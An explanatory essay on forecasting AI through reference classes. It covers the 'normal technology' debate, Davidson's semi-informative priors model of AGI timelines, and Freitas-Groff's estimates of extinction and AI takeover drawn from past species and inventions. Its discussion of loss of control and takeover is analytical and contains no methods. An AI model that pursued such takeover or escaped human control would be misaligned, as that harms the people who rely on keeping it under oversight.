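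It is sometimes possible to estimate the probability of an event that nobody has observed. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, discuss the example of asteroids in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as energy rises, so they can estimate how often impacts larger than any on record will happen. No comparable law relates the frequency of small AI accidents to that of large ones.

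Forecasters can also replace extinction with a milder outcome, such as a million deaths, which has happened often enough to study. They then have to assume that whatever makes a technology kill a million people also makes it more likely to kill everyone. Or they can use general knowledge to decide which features matter. Franklin allows this as long as others can cross-examine it, but he also warns that people tend to overweight very rare disasters. Arguing that some feature of AI makes it dangerous means reasoning about how AI works, which is the inside view that reference classes were supposed to limit.

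### Five classes for AI

The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026) presents the public debate as a choice between treating AI as a new species and treating it as similar enough to past revolutionary technologies that they can guide how we deal with it. Other writers have suggested at least three more reference classes.

Russell, the best-known advocate of the species comparison, calls it the gorilla problem in *Human Compatible*. He argues that the gorillas' future now depends on what a more intelligent species decides, and that people may put themselves in the same position by building superhuman machines. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and likens advanced AI to another intelligent life form, something humans have not dealt with since the Neanderthals died out.

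The economist Robin Hanson compares AI with earlier jumps in economic growth. World output grew slowly among foragers, much faster after farming and faster again after industry, and he argues that intelligent machines could bring a third jump of similar size. Mueller provides the reference class of predicted catastrophes. In a 2017 talk, the novelist Charles Stross described corporations as slow AIs, artificial agents that people set up and that then pursue their own goals. Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology* proposes a similar idea as a third option in the debate.

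| Class | Proponent | Feature treated as relevant | What follows for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies, such as electricity | Narayanan and Kapoor | People must build products and reorganise work before a technology changes much | Effects take decades, and people stay in control |
| Newly dominant species | Russell | Greater general intelligence than the species that dominated before | Humans may lose control of their future |
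| Past shifts in economic growth | Hanson | Removal of the main limit on production | Output could double in weeks instead of years |
| Predicted catastrophes | Mueller | Intellectuals forecast disaster | The forecasts are probably exaggerated |
| Corporations | Stross | Artificial agents with goals of their own and more power than any one person | Lasting harm that law only partly restrains |

These classes all assume that powerful AI exists and are used to predict what it will do, so they can't be used to judge whether it is feasible. To estimate when AGI will arrive, the researcher Tom Davidson uses four other classes, drawn from past research efforts.

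Choosing among these classes also means trading similarity against the number of cases, as it did for Anna. Economic growth has jumped only twice, and an outcome that followed both jumps could easily have had a 50 percent chance each time, since a fair coin lands heads twice in a row a quarter of the time. Only one species has ever come to dominate the planet by intelligence. There are millions of corporations, with excellent records, but they least resemble the machines people fear, because they consist of people who can refuse orders, go home or give evidence in court.

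The class of predicted catastrophes differs in grouping claims about technologies instead of the technologies themselves. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) similarly argues that crazy things rarely happen, so predictions of the largest and fastest transformation in history deserve suspicion before anyone looks at the details. This is a sensible place to start, but by Reichenbach's reasoning we should switch to a narrower class as soon as we have good information about one. Williams roughly accepts this. He thinks that none of the sceptics' arguments is decisive, and that the best of them concern how fast and how far AI will go, not the direction.

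### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, makes the fullest case for a single class. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep control of, rather than "a separate species". The word does not mean minor, since their examples include electricity and the internet. They present their view as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. The prediction is their median outcome, and they give no probabilities.

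Narayanan and Kapoor separate four steps that people often treat as one. *Invention* produces a new method, such as the large language model. *Innovation* turns it into products. *Adoption* is a person's or firm's decision to use one, and *diffusion* is the wider spread through the economy, during which organisations, skills and laws adjust. A laboratory can speed up invention without speeding up the rest. They therefore expect economic change to take decades, and more and more human work to consist of controlling AI. Because they reject a sudden takeoff in AI's abilities, they see no use in planning for what comes after that stage.

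They offer evidence that adoption is slow. In an earlier survey of about fifty uses of software that predicts individuals' behaviour, such as who will commit another crime, they found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. A hospital tool for detecting sepsis looked accurate in its maker's tests but later missed two thirds of cases. By August 2024, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

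AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes these findings but disputes what they show. Its main objection on speed is that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, while the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals rarely buy new prediction software, but one study found that 76 percent of doctors were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without asking their institutions. Because chatbots are general and somewhat human-like, people can consult them much as they would a colleague, which skips many of the steps that slowed the adoption of electricity. AI developers face even fewer obstacles, since they know the technology best and are subject to little regulation.

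AI Futures Project's deeper disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does better research. In 2025, the group expected this to begin within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor had already responded to such forecasts by arguing that AI's role in AI research would probably grow gradually. AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no sudden jump, but argues that continuous progress can still be dangerously steep, like the slopes of Mount Everest.

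So far, employment and GDP have moved about as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expected, while METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic fits their critics' account better.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since qualified the thesis. In a July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework is correct "unless and until" a discontinuity arrives, and that recursive self-improvement could be one. In a note about Anthropic's figures on automation, Narayanan still expects no such break by default, citing software engineering as a precedent. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. Narayanan adds that "full" self-improvement, with no people in the loop, is where the balance of control between humans and AI could fail, and considers such self-improvement a better target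 for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepted the comparison with past technologies for jobs but not for danger, because AI has abilities that surprise even its developers. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in their newsletter that their views on the two subjects had always rested on different arguments. They argue that jobs change slowly because new technology spreads slowly, while the risk of misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders, and an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They want governments to prepare society to withstand attacks, which they think would do more good than trying to keep dangerous models out of circulation.

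This reply means that one technology can belong to different classes for different questions. A technology's need for years of reorganisation is relevant to forecasting wages but not to forecasting cyberattacks. The electricity comparison therefore counts as evidence of AI's safety only when the harm in question would also have to wait for offices and factories to change.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor observe that two contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them. Whether a person thinks of AI as a tool or as a species largely determines which facts seem relevant to them, and those facts then seem to confirm their original view.

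### Whether any class applies

In a 2010 LessWrong essay, *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky complained that people announce a reference class in order to stop discussing the details. They dismiss the other side's details as the inside view, which they consider unreliable. The opponent then names a different class, and the two sides keep countering each other's classes in what Yudkowsky calls "reference class tennis". He accepts the outside view for tasks like students' essays, where the new case closely resembles the old ones. For an event as novel as superhuman AI, he would rather reason about causes and settle for vague predictions.

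The complaint is fair when someone names a reference class and refuses to discuss it further. But Kahneman's curriculum team and Newcomb both went wrong when they reasoned causally about a novel event, and Yudkowsky's reply does not remove that risk. He also draws on past cases, as in his essay on fire alarms.

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say that extinction caused by AI has no reference class. Their essay on risk probabilities places events on a spectrum by how closely they resemble the events they are compared with, and calls the difference "a matter of degree, not kind". Coin tosses resemble one another almost perfectly. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20 percent depending on the data, which is good enough for an insurer. Political events are harder to classify. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro, which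 had no precedent, could still count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor place AI extinction well beyond such cases. They think that none of the comparisons people have made, with the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

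They can hold this view and still compare AI with electricity, because many technologies have spread slowly, but humans have never gone extinct. They object to governments basing policy on these probabilities, because a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people could not reject. They don't object to forecasting as an academic exercise.

Still, the lack of a reference class is no reason to think the risk is small. If past cases support no estimate, they do not support 0.01 percent any more than 10 percent. A government that leaves AI unregulated is also taking a risk, with no better statistics than a government that restricts it. So the argument depends on the political question of who should have to justify their position when nobody has good numbers.

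Freitas-Groff, who collected reference classes for AI catastrophe while granting that none fits well, argues that disagreement among the classes is informative. One reason is that any chance of an alarming class being right sets a minimum for the overall estimate. If a person thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the right class is one with a 30 percent rate of catastrophe, their overall estimate must be at least 6 percent, even if every other class gives zero. To get close to zero, they would need to be nearly certain that the alarming class is wrong, which is hard without a rule for choosing. The same reasoning works against people who are sure of doom, if they admit that a reassuring class might be right.

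The weakness of this answer is that the result depends on who draws up the list. Five classes with hypothetical rates of 0, 0.1, 1, 10 and 30 percent average about 8 percent when weighted equally. Adding ten classes of harmless inventions, each with a rate of zero, lowers the average to below 3 percent, although nobody has learned anything about AI. Someone could inflate the figure just as easily by listing a dozen species that humans drove to extinction. The weights have to come from an argument about which features matter, so this approach still needs the causal reasoning that Yudkowsky recommends.

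When reference classes disagree, comparing them can also show which facts would help decide between them. Narayanan and AI Futures Project disagree about nearly everything else, but both think the comparison with electricity would fail if AI began to improve itself recursively. If AI systems begin to design their successors without human involvement, Narayanan's own condition for giving up the framework may be met. If that has not happened by 2035, the critics' ten years will have passed.

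## A model of when AGI arrives, from past research efforts

The fullest attempt to use reference classes to estimate when AGI will arrive is Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). It addresses only the feasibility question.

Davidson asks readers to imagine someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field of AI. Every year since, this person has received a short bulletin giving the number of people working on AI, the computing power they use, and whether anyone has built AGI. As of 2021, no one has. Davidson asks what chance this person should give to AGI arriving by the end of 2036. He chose that year so that readers could compare his result with a 2016 blog post by Holden Karnofsky, the head of Open Philanthropy, who had put the chance of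 transformative AI within twenty years above 10 percent.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of the past N days. Simply taking the share of past successes gives 100 percent, even after three days, which is far too confident. Laplace supposed instead that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising every day, and that before the first day every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After N sunrises in N days, the chance of another is

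(N + 1) / (N + 2)

The rule gives the same answer as counting would if we had seen one extra day with a sunrise and one without before the count began.

For AGI, each year of research is a trial, and every trial so far has failed. After n failures, Laplace's rule gives the next year a chance of 1/(n + 2). There were 64 failures from 1957 to 2020, so the chance for 2021 was 1 in 66. If that year failed too, the chance for 2022 was 1 in 67, and so on. The probability that all sixteen years up to 2036 fail is

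65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80

That leaves a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036.

At the beginning of the record, before any failures, the rule gives the first year of research a 50 percent chance of success and the first ten years together a 91 percent chance. Davidson objects that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, which people could have known in 1956. Because the rule's initial estimate is much too high, its forecast is still too high after 64 years without success.

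The rule's early predictions also depend on the length we choose for a trial. If a trial lasts two years instead of one, the chance of success in the first decade is 83 percent. If it lasts a month, the chance is 99 percent, although the decade contains the same amount of research.

People often use a casual version of the rule when they say that something will probably last for about as much more time as it already has. Davidson's counterexample is a building that has stood for a month. Nobody should expect it to come down in another month, because we know that other buildings last for decades.

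### The four inputs

Davidson keeps the structure of Laplace's rule but lets the user choose four things that Laplace's calculation had fixed:

- The *first-trial probability* is the chance that the first year of serious effort would have produced AGI. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2.
- The *number of virtual successes* determines how quickly failures lower the estimate. Laplace's imaginary extra sunrise is one virtual success.
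- The *start date* is when failures begin to count. Davidson mostly uses 1956.
- The *definition of a trial* is a calendar year in the simplest version, but it can also be a given increase in research or computing power.

Virtual successes are the hardest of these to picture. If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, the chance of success in the next trial after n failures is

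1 / (N + n/v)

Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and fifty years pass without success. With one virtual success, the estimated chance of success in the next year falls to 1/150. With 0.1 virtual successes, it falls to 1/600, which Davidson considers too large a drop, because fifty failures are unsurprising when each year had only a 1 percent chance. With ten, it falls only to 1/105, which he considers too small a drop given how little anyone knew about the task's difficulty. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1, though the choice matters little when the first-trial probability is low.

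One could argue that people have been trying to automate their work since about 5000 BC. Counting each of the nearly seven thousand years of failure since then as a full trial lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2 percent. But technology hardly changed from one ancient year to the next, so Davidson counts an ancient year as a small fraction of a modern one, in proportion to population, economic growth or technological progress. The millennia before 1956 then amount to between 139 and 220 trials, depending on the measure, and the chance by 2036 rises back to about 3 percent if the first-trial probability is 1/300.

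### The formula for one virtual success

With one virtual success, the mathematics is simple enough to do on paper. After n failures, the chance of success in the next trial is 1/(N + n), so the chance of failure is (N + n − 1)/(N + n). If that trial fails, the chance that the one after it also fails is (N + n)/(N + n + 1). When we multiply m of these fractions together, each numerator cancels the denominator before it, and what remains is

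P(no success in the next m trials) = (N + n − 1) / (N + n + m − 1)

Subtracting this from 1 gives

P(success within the next m trials) = m / (N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2, and it gives 16/81, or 20 percent, as before. Davidson's central first-trial probability is 1/300, so with 64 failures and 16 years to go, the formula gives 16/379, or 4.2 percent.

Under this formula, the chance of success within the first N − 1 trials, judged before the first trial, is exactly one half. Choosing 1/300 therefore implies that a well-informed person in 1956 should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within 299 years.

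The 64 years of failure make little difference to the estimate. If we ignore them by setting n to zero, the chance of success in sixteen years is 16/315, or 5.1 percent instead of 4.2. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is weak evidence against its arriving soon. Anyone who thinks the chance is far below 5 percent must have another reason, such as a belief that the task was always going to take many centuries.

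### The same calculation at the end of 2026

Nobody has yet built AGI in the full sense of matching people at virtually every cognitive task. The best models of November 2026 still fell short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its own staff on every task it tried, for example. Running the formula from the end of 2026 means setting n to 70 and m to 10, with N still at 300:

10 / (300 + 70 + 10 − 1) = 10/379 ≈ 2.6%

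The denominator has not changed, because both calculations end in 2036. The chance has fallen almost entirely because six of the sixteen years have passed. The chance of AGI within the next sixteen years is still 4.2 percent, and the chance for the coming year has fallen only from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370.

We learn oddly little from those six years because the yearly bulletin records only whether AGI has arrived, and each year it had not. The formula would therefore treat a year in which AI proved the Riemann hypothesis the same as a year of research that led nowhere.

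Davidson wanted an outside view that did not depend on opinions about how close AI had come to AGI, so he deliberately excluded comparisons between AI and people, estimates of how much of the work was already done, and researchers' forecasts. He presents the result as a prior that readers should update with this other evidence. In 2021 he thought the limits of existing systems were a reason to lower the probability for the next few years, while surveys of researchers and a colleague's estimates of the computing power required were reasons to raise it for the coming decades.

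A reader in 2026 has much stronger evidence to add, but the model doesn't determine how much weight to give it. If the reader judges that the progress since 2021 was three times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't, the 2.6 percent becomes about 7.5 percent. If the progress was ten times as likely, it becomes about 21 percent. Choosing between three and ten requires the judgement about how AI works that Davidson set aside.

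### Four reference classes for the first-trial probability

The model's output depends almost entirely on N. Davidson chose it by looking at four reference classes, and he describes all the arguments from them as fairly weak. The third column below gives the formula's result, as of the end of 2020, for each value he derived.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 | Davidson's view of the class |
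|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a serious research field is trying to build | At least 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | 0.5%; 4.2%; 12% | Most informative |
| Major technologies that research fields were trying to build in 2020 | At most 1/100, or 1/300 on stricter assumptions | 8.9% or 4.2% | Weakly informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | At most 1/130 | 7.7% | Somewhat informative |
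| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6.4% | Least informative |

**Ambitious technology pursued by a serious field.** Davidson lists 11 examples of scientific and technical goals that researchers reached, with a median time of 75 years. A technology must also be feasible to belong in this class. A supplement to the report, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, counts a technology as feasible if a large proportion of experts say it will eventually be possible and a reasonable proportion say it may be possible within some decades. The second condition partly conflicts with the decision to exclude researchers' forecasts, because it still relies a little on their opinions about timing.

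Davidson admits that the 11 examples are not a fair sample, because they leave out fields that failed. Lists of mistaken experts have the same survivorship bias. If the sample were fair, a median of 75 years would imply a first-trial probability of 1/76 and a 10 percent chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson tried to correct for the bias with a cautious estimate of 1/300, which gives a field a 25 percent chance of success in its first century.

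This correction is a judgement, but we can work out how many missing failures it implies. At least six of the 11 projects finished within 75 years. Under the cautious estimate of 1/300 for the first-trial probability, about a fifth of all projects should finish in that time. Six is a fifth of 30, so this estimate implies that about 30 fields seriously attempted something this ambitious and that the list leaves out about 19 of them. The floor of 1/3000 implies about 250 attempts. The optimistic estimate of 1/50 fits only if the list leaves out no failures at all. A historian who counted the attempts could narrow this range a good deal.

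**Technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020.** This class is a check on the method. Giving a generous first-trial probability to every major technology that researchers were pursuing might lead us to predict a revolution every few years. Davidson supposes that there were ten such technologies in 2020 and that we should expect fewer than half of one to arrive in a decade. If researchers had failed at each for a century, a first-trial probability of 1/100 would give each a 10/209 chance of arriving in the next ten years, and we should expect about 0.48 of them to arrive. A higher first-trial probability would predict too many. Davidson puts little trust in the exact numbers, since both the ten and the half are guesses.

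**Transformative developments.** Some people doubt AGI because they think it would change the world too much to be realistic. Davidson quantifies this doubt by estimating how often such changes happen. He assumes that history contains two, and that the chance of another in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. The result is an upper limit on the chance of AGI, because AGI can't be more likely than a transformative development of any kind. He grants that very few past developments, and possibly none, had an impact like AGI's.

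**Mathematical conjectures.** AI Impacts examined notable conjectures that had not been chosen for their difficulty, and found that an unsolved one had about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in the next year of research. At that rate, about half would be settled within 118 years. Davidson thinks this reference class has the best data of the four but is the least relevant, because proving a conjecture has little in common with building AGI.

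The conjecture rate is also out of date and would be hard to update. AI Impacts measured it on human effort, before AI began settling conjectures, and a rate measured now would presumably be higher. But the increase would come from AI progress, which Davidson meant to exclude, so using a 2026 rate would bring an inside view into a model meant to rely on reference classes.

Only the first and last of the four classes keep the first-trial probability from being tiny, since the other two supply only upper bounds. Davidson gives the last class the least weight, so within this model the case for taking AGI seriously rests mostly on the first class's 11 successes, which are also the examples most exposed to selection bias.

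### How much depends on the first-trial probability

Davidson settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value, and thinks it would be hard to justify anything below 1/3000 or above 1/50. Here is what the formula gives across these values, counting in calendar years from 1956:

| First-trial probability | Years to even odds, as seen in 1956 | AGI by 2036, from the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, from the end of 2026 |
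|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 49 | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 999 | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 1/3000 | 2,999 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The probability of AGI by 2036 varies by a factor of 24 across the range of first-trial probabilities that Davidson thinks defensible. Doubling a small first-trial probability nearly doubles the result, but doubling a large one has less effect because the failures since 1956 then lower the result more.

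Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a helpful plain explanation of the model, mistakenly gives Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability as 4 percent. That figure is the model's resulting chance of AGI by 2036. Entering 4 percent as the first-trial probability would give a 15 percent chance by 2036, nearly four times too high.

### Counting research and computing power

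A calendar year is a crude unit, because far more people work on AI now than in 1960. Davidson's alternative comes from a standard economic model of research:

dA/dt = δ · L · A^φ

Here A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ measures how much past progress speeds up or slows down new progress. If φ is below 1, as data on twentieth-century research suggest, then A rises by a fixed percentage for each 1 percent rise in cumulative researcher-years. Davidson assumes that each 1 percent improvement in the technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Each 1 percent increase in cumulative research then also has a constant chance of producing AGI, so he treats each such increase as one trial.

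He then sets the chance per trial so that a field growing at an ordinary speed of 4.3 percent a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014, gets the same answer as before. AI research was growing by about 11 percent a year, judging by the number of papers, so each calendar year counts as roughly two and a half ordinary ones. The 64 failures become 160, the 16 remaining years become 40, and the formula gives 40/499, or 8 percent. Starting from the end of 2026, with the same rate of growth, the figure would be about 5 percent.

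In the computing version, each trial is a 1 percent increase in the largest amount of computation used to train an AI system. This requires converting between research and computation. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given score on an image recognition test 44-fold in seven years, which is about five and a half halvings. Total research roughly doubled over the same period, so Davidson treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computation.

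He also forecast that the price of computing would fall a hundredfold by 2036, and that the cost of the largest training run would rise from about $4.6 million in 2020 to between $100 million and $100 billion. The model gives a 7 percent chance of AGI by 2036 with the lower budget and 13 percent with the higher.

Davidson averaged these results with others based on comparisons with the human brain. For one of these, he starts counting failures only when an AI system first uses as much computation as a brain performs in two weeks. Developers passed that point so recently that there are hardly any failures to count, which keeps the probability high. The average for the computing version is 15 percent. Davidson calls the brain comparisons highly speculative, and they depart somewhat from his plan to ignore the details of how someone might build AGI.

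### The estimate for 2036

Davidson gives each version of the model a starting weight, then adjusts the weights for the fact that AGI had not arrived by 2020. If two versions start with equal weight, and one gave that outcome a 50 percent chance and the other 25 percent, the first ends up with twice the weight of the second. He also reserves some weight for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and this share grows each year that AGI does not arrive.

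| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on research | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on computing | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **AGI by 2036** | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| **AGI by 2100** | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The high case also puts most of its weight on counting failures from 2000, roughly when a very rich buyer could first afford computing power comparable to a brain's. Davidson says he set the weights by intuition, and he published an online tool where readers can enter their own.

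Davidson also calculated that if nobody built AGI by the end of 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would drop from 8 to 4.6 percent. Nobody did, so the starting point for anyone using the model today is 4.6 percent or a little less, provided its forecasts of research and spending have held up. In 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80 percent chance that something close to AGI would exist before 2100, four times Davidson's central figure for that date. The definitions differ, but much of the gap probably comes from what the experts knew about AI and the isolated person did not.

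### Objections and replies

Three academic reviews accompanied Davidson's report, and forum readers added their own criticisms. In the comments on his forum post *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (2021), the forecaster Nuño Sempere defended Laplace's rule. He pointed out that the Dartmouth organisers were very optimistic, expecting ten people to make a significant advance in a single summer. He added that if we rule out AGI before 2028, Laplace's rule gives about a 10 percent chance of AGI by 2036, well within Davidson's own range. Davidson replied that on the same assumption his central figure would fall to about 4 percent. He said optimism in 1956 was some reason for a higher first-trial probability, but not one of 50 percent, since even his best examples of quick progress took more than fifty years on average and the list omitted the failures.

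Davidson's strongest reply relies on the possibility that AGI is impossible. Suppose we start with 20 percent weight on impossibility and 80 percent on Laplace's rule. The 64 years of failure are very unlikely under Laplace's rule, so by 2020 the weight on impossibility has risen above 90 percent, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is below 2 percent. If we replace the rule's first-trial probability with 1/100, the weight on impossibility rises only to 29 percent and the chance by 2036 is 6.3 percent, so the lower first-trial probability gives the higher forecast. Laplace's rule gives a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036 only if we were certain from the start that AGI was possible.

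Sempere also suspected Davidson of counting the same evidence twice. We call AGI "highly ambitious" partly because 65 years of work have not produced it, so it would be a mistake to lower the first-trial probability because AGI is ambitious and then lower the estimate again because of the 65 years. Davidson answered that the label would have been fair in 1956, because a machine that could do nearly all human work was already plainly ambitious. But he conceded that knowing about the later failure may have influenced his preferred range, and that if it did, the range is too low. We can't cleanly remove this kind of hindsight, because nobody wrote down a first-trial probability in 1956.

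Other critics objected to the assumption that the yearly chance of AGI is constant, since AGI could hardly have arrived in 1957, whatever its chance in 2030. One reader of the LessWrong version of the Epoch AI explanation, *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, denied that a "first trial" was clear-cut or could have a sensible probability, and called the resulting prior "useless". Davidson discussed the objection to a constant chance at greatest length in a reply to two of his reviewers, Hájek and his fellow philosopher Jeremy Strasser. He agreed that the assumption is false but argued that it does little harm.

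To show this, he built a version in which AGI requires several independent achievements, which gives almost no chance of success in the early years. If we keep the chance of success in the first century at 25 percent, the probability of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2 percent to 5.4 percent with two required achievements and 6.9 percent with a hundred, because probability moves from the early years to later ones. This answers the objection about 1957. It is a weaker answer for someone who believes that several separate obstacles remain, because the version assumes only that at least one does. Even if each obstacle had Laplace's generous 1/2 chance of being overcome in the first year, the chance of overcoming three independent obstacles by 2036, after all three had survived 64 years, would be below 1 percent.

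One academic reviewer called the report the most serious attempt of its kind, but would not have bet money on its conclusions. The reviewer mainly objected that a single probability doesn't show how unsure we are. We give heads a 50 percent chance both for a coin we know is fair and for a coin we know nothing about, though perhaps we should treat the two differently. The reviewer preferred to keep a set of weighted probabilities and choose the action with the least possible regret.

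Davidson replied with an example. Suppose that investing in AI safety research is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far off, and that not investing is worth 1 either way. AGI is near in one of five equally plausible forecasts and far off in the other four. Investing is then worth 3/5 on average, which is less than 1, so a person who maximises the average does not invest. But not investing loses 2 if AGI is near, whereas investing loses only 1 if it is far off, so a person who wants to limit the worst regret invests. Davidson accepted that averaging his versions into one figure suits only the first kind of person. The example also shows why an 8 percent chance can justify very different decisions.

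The reviewer also doubted that the list of considerations was complete. A government might turn against AI research, or a country might attack a rival that seemed close to AGI, and either event would change the yearly chance of AGI. Davidson agreed that his report was one perspective and probably missed some factors. *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) opens with another complaint, contrasting papers that state their assumptions at the start with papers that scatter them and make readers dig. The published report lists its inputs in a table, but spreads the reasons for them over many pages and four supplements.

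Some readers wondered whether the same method would make any wild idea look likely. One suggested applying it to mind reading, or to medicine that extends life faster than people age, and Davidson agreed that it could be used for other technologies. In the report he considers the philosopher's stone, which was supposed to turn lead into gold. People searched for it for centuries, no serious field is looking for it now, and there are good reasons to think it impossible, so every input would be less favourable than for AGI. This is a fair defence of the formula, but the user still has to choose sensible inputs.

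A better test would apply the method to the past. Davidson suggested collecting the technologies that people in 1920 thought would matter most in the twentieth century, applying the model to each, and checking whether about as many arrived as the model predicted. He left this for future research. The test would need a list made in 1920 that included the technologies nobody managed to build.

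## A model of how dangerous AI will be, from past threats and inventions

Davidson's model covers only the arrival of AGI. In 2023 the economist Zach Freitas-Groff tried something similar for how dangerous AI will be. He gathered past cases in which something new and powerful appeared, such as a more intelligent species or a frightening invention, and worked out how often it destroyed or displaced those already there. He knew of no earlier attempt to do this for superhuman AI, and he called his own a rough exercise that readers should adjust with other arguments.

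He estimated the extent of extinction and of what he calls takeover. Extinction means that every human dies, so it excludes a world in which a few people live on under permanent AI rule. Takeover is the share of resources otherwise available to people that superhuman AI would end up controlling. AI running most of the economy would therefore count as a large takeover even if it did so for everyone's benefit.

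His estimates of the probability of extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with an average of 0.03 percent or 4 percent, depending on how he averages. His estimates of AI's share of resources range from 5 to 60 percent, with an average of 16 or 26 percent.

Most of his reference classes begin after the new species or invention has appeared, so to estimate the risk by 2070, their figures still have to be multiplied by the chance that somebody builds superhuman AI early enough.

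### What each class measures

The table gives his figures for the first fifty years of superhuman AI. He weighted the averages because he trusted some ways of counting more than others.

| Class | What he counted | Extinction, range | Extinction, average | AI's share of resources, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Other species that died out after it arrived, and the land and animals it took | 0–67% | 6.7% | 6% |
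| Other threats to human existence | Published risk estimates for asteroids, engineered diseases and so on | 0–0.056% | 0.005% | – |
| Past inventions | Extinctions and transformations among inventions that might have caused them | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% | 14% |
| AI systems so far | Deaths in recorded incidents, and work that machines could take over | 0–0.10% | 0.07% | 31% |
| Faulty products | Recalls of cars, drugs and meat | 0–59% | 2.3% | – |
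| Governments and companies | Spending, assets and employees | – | – | 20% |

In the overall average, Freitas-Groff gave the most weight to the species class, then to the other threats, and far less to the rest.

The other threats are a benchmark for how hard it is to kill everybody. He included only those whose odds somebody had estimated from data. They range from a terrorist attack with a disease that kills eight billion people, at about 1 in 90,000 a year, to a collapse of the vacuum of space, at 1 in 10⁶⁶⁰. He thinks these figures are probably too low as a guide to AI because a machine pursuing a goal, unlike an asteroid, might go after the survivors.

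He found the record of existing AI systems nearly useless for estimating the risk of extinction. It contains at most a few dozen deadly incidents. He had to fit statistical curves to these and extend the curves to eight billion deaths, and none of them passed a goodness-of-fit test.

In the same data, about one in nine major AI companies had had a "critical" incident, one that killed or nearly killed many people or caused serious disruption on a national scale. If each of nine companies independently has an 11 percent risk, the chance that at least one of them has such an incident is 65 percent. Freitas-Groff's extinction estimate rises ten- to a hundredfold when he treats each company, patent or publication as a separate source of risk, rather than AI as a whole. He admits that the risks would not be fully independent.

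Product recalls can be used to support almost any view of AI, depending on what counts as a defect. Within fifty years of production, 59 percent of American car models are recalled, but the chance of dying from recalled meat is, on his assumptions, about 2 in 10 billion.

### Why the species class gives the high figures

Only one of the reference classes gives extinction odds of around 50 percent or more on its own, and only because of what humans did to large animals. About half of the world's megafauna species, such as mammoths and giant ground sloths, died out between roughly 38,000 and 2,000 BCE, as people spread across the globe. Counted by genus, 67 percent died out.

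But humans are only one case, and other clever animals have not caused extinctions on a similar scale. So Freitas-Groff also divided the figure for humans by the number of species that might count as newly intelligent.

| Which species count as newly intelligent | Megafauna species lost per arrival | Megafauna genera lost per arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 50% | 67% |
| Great apes (8 species in 4 genera) | 6.3% | 17% |
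| All primates (450 species in 72 genera) | 0.1% | 0.9% |

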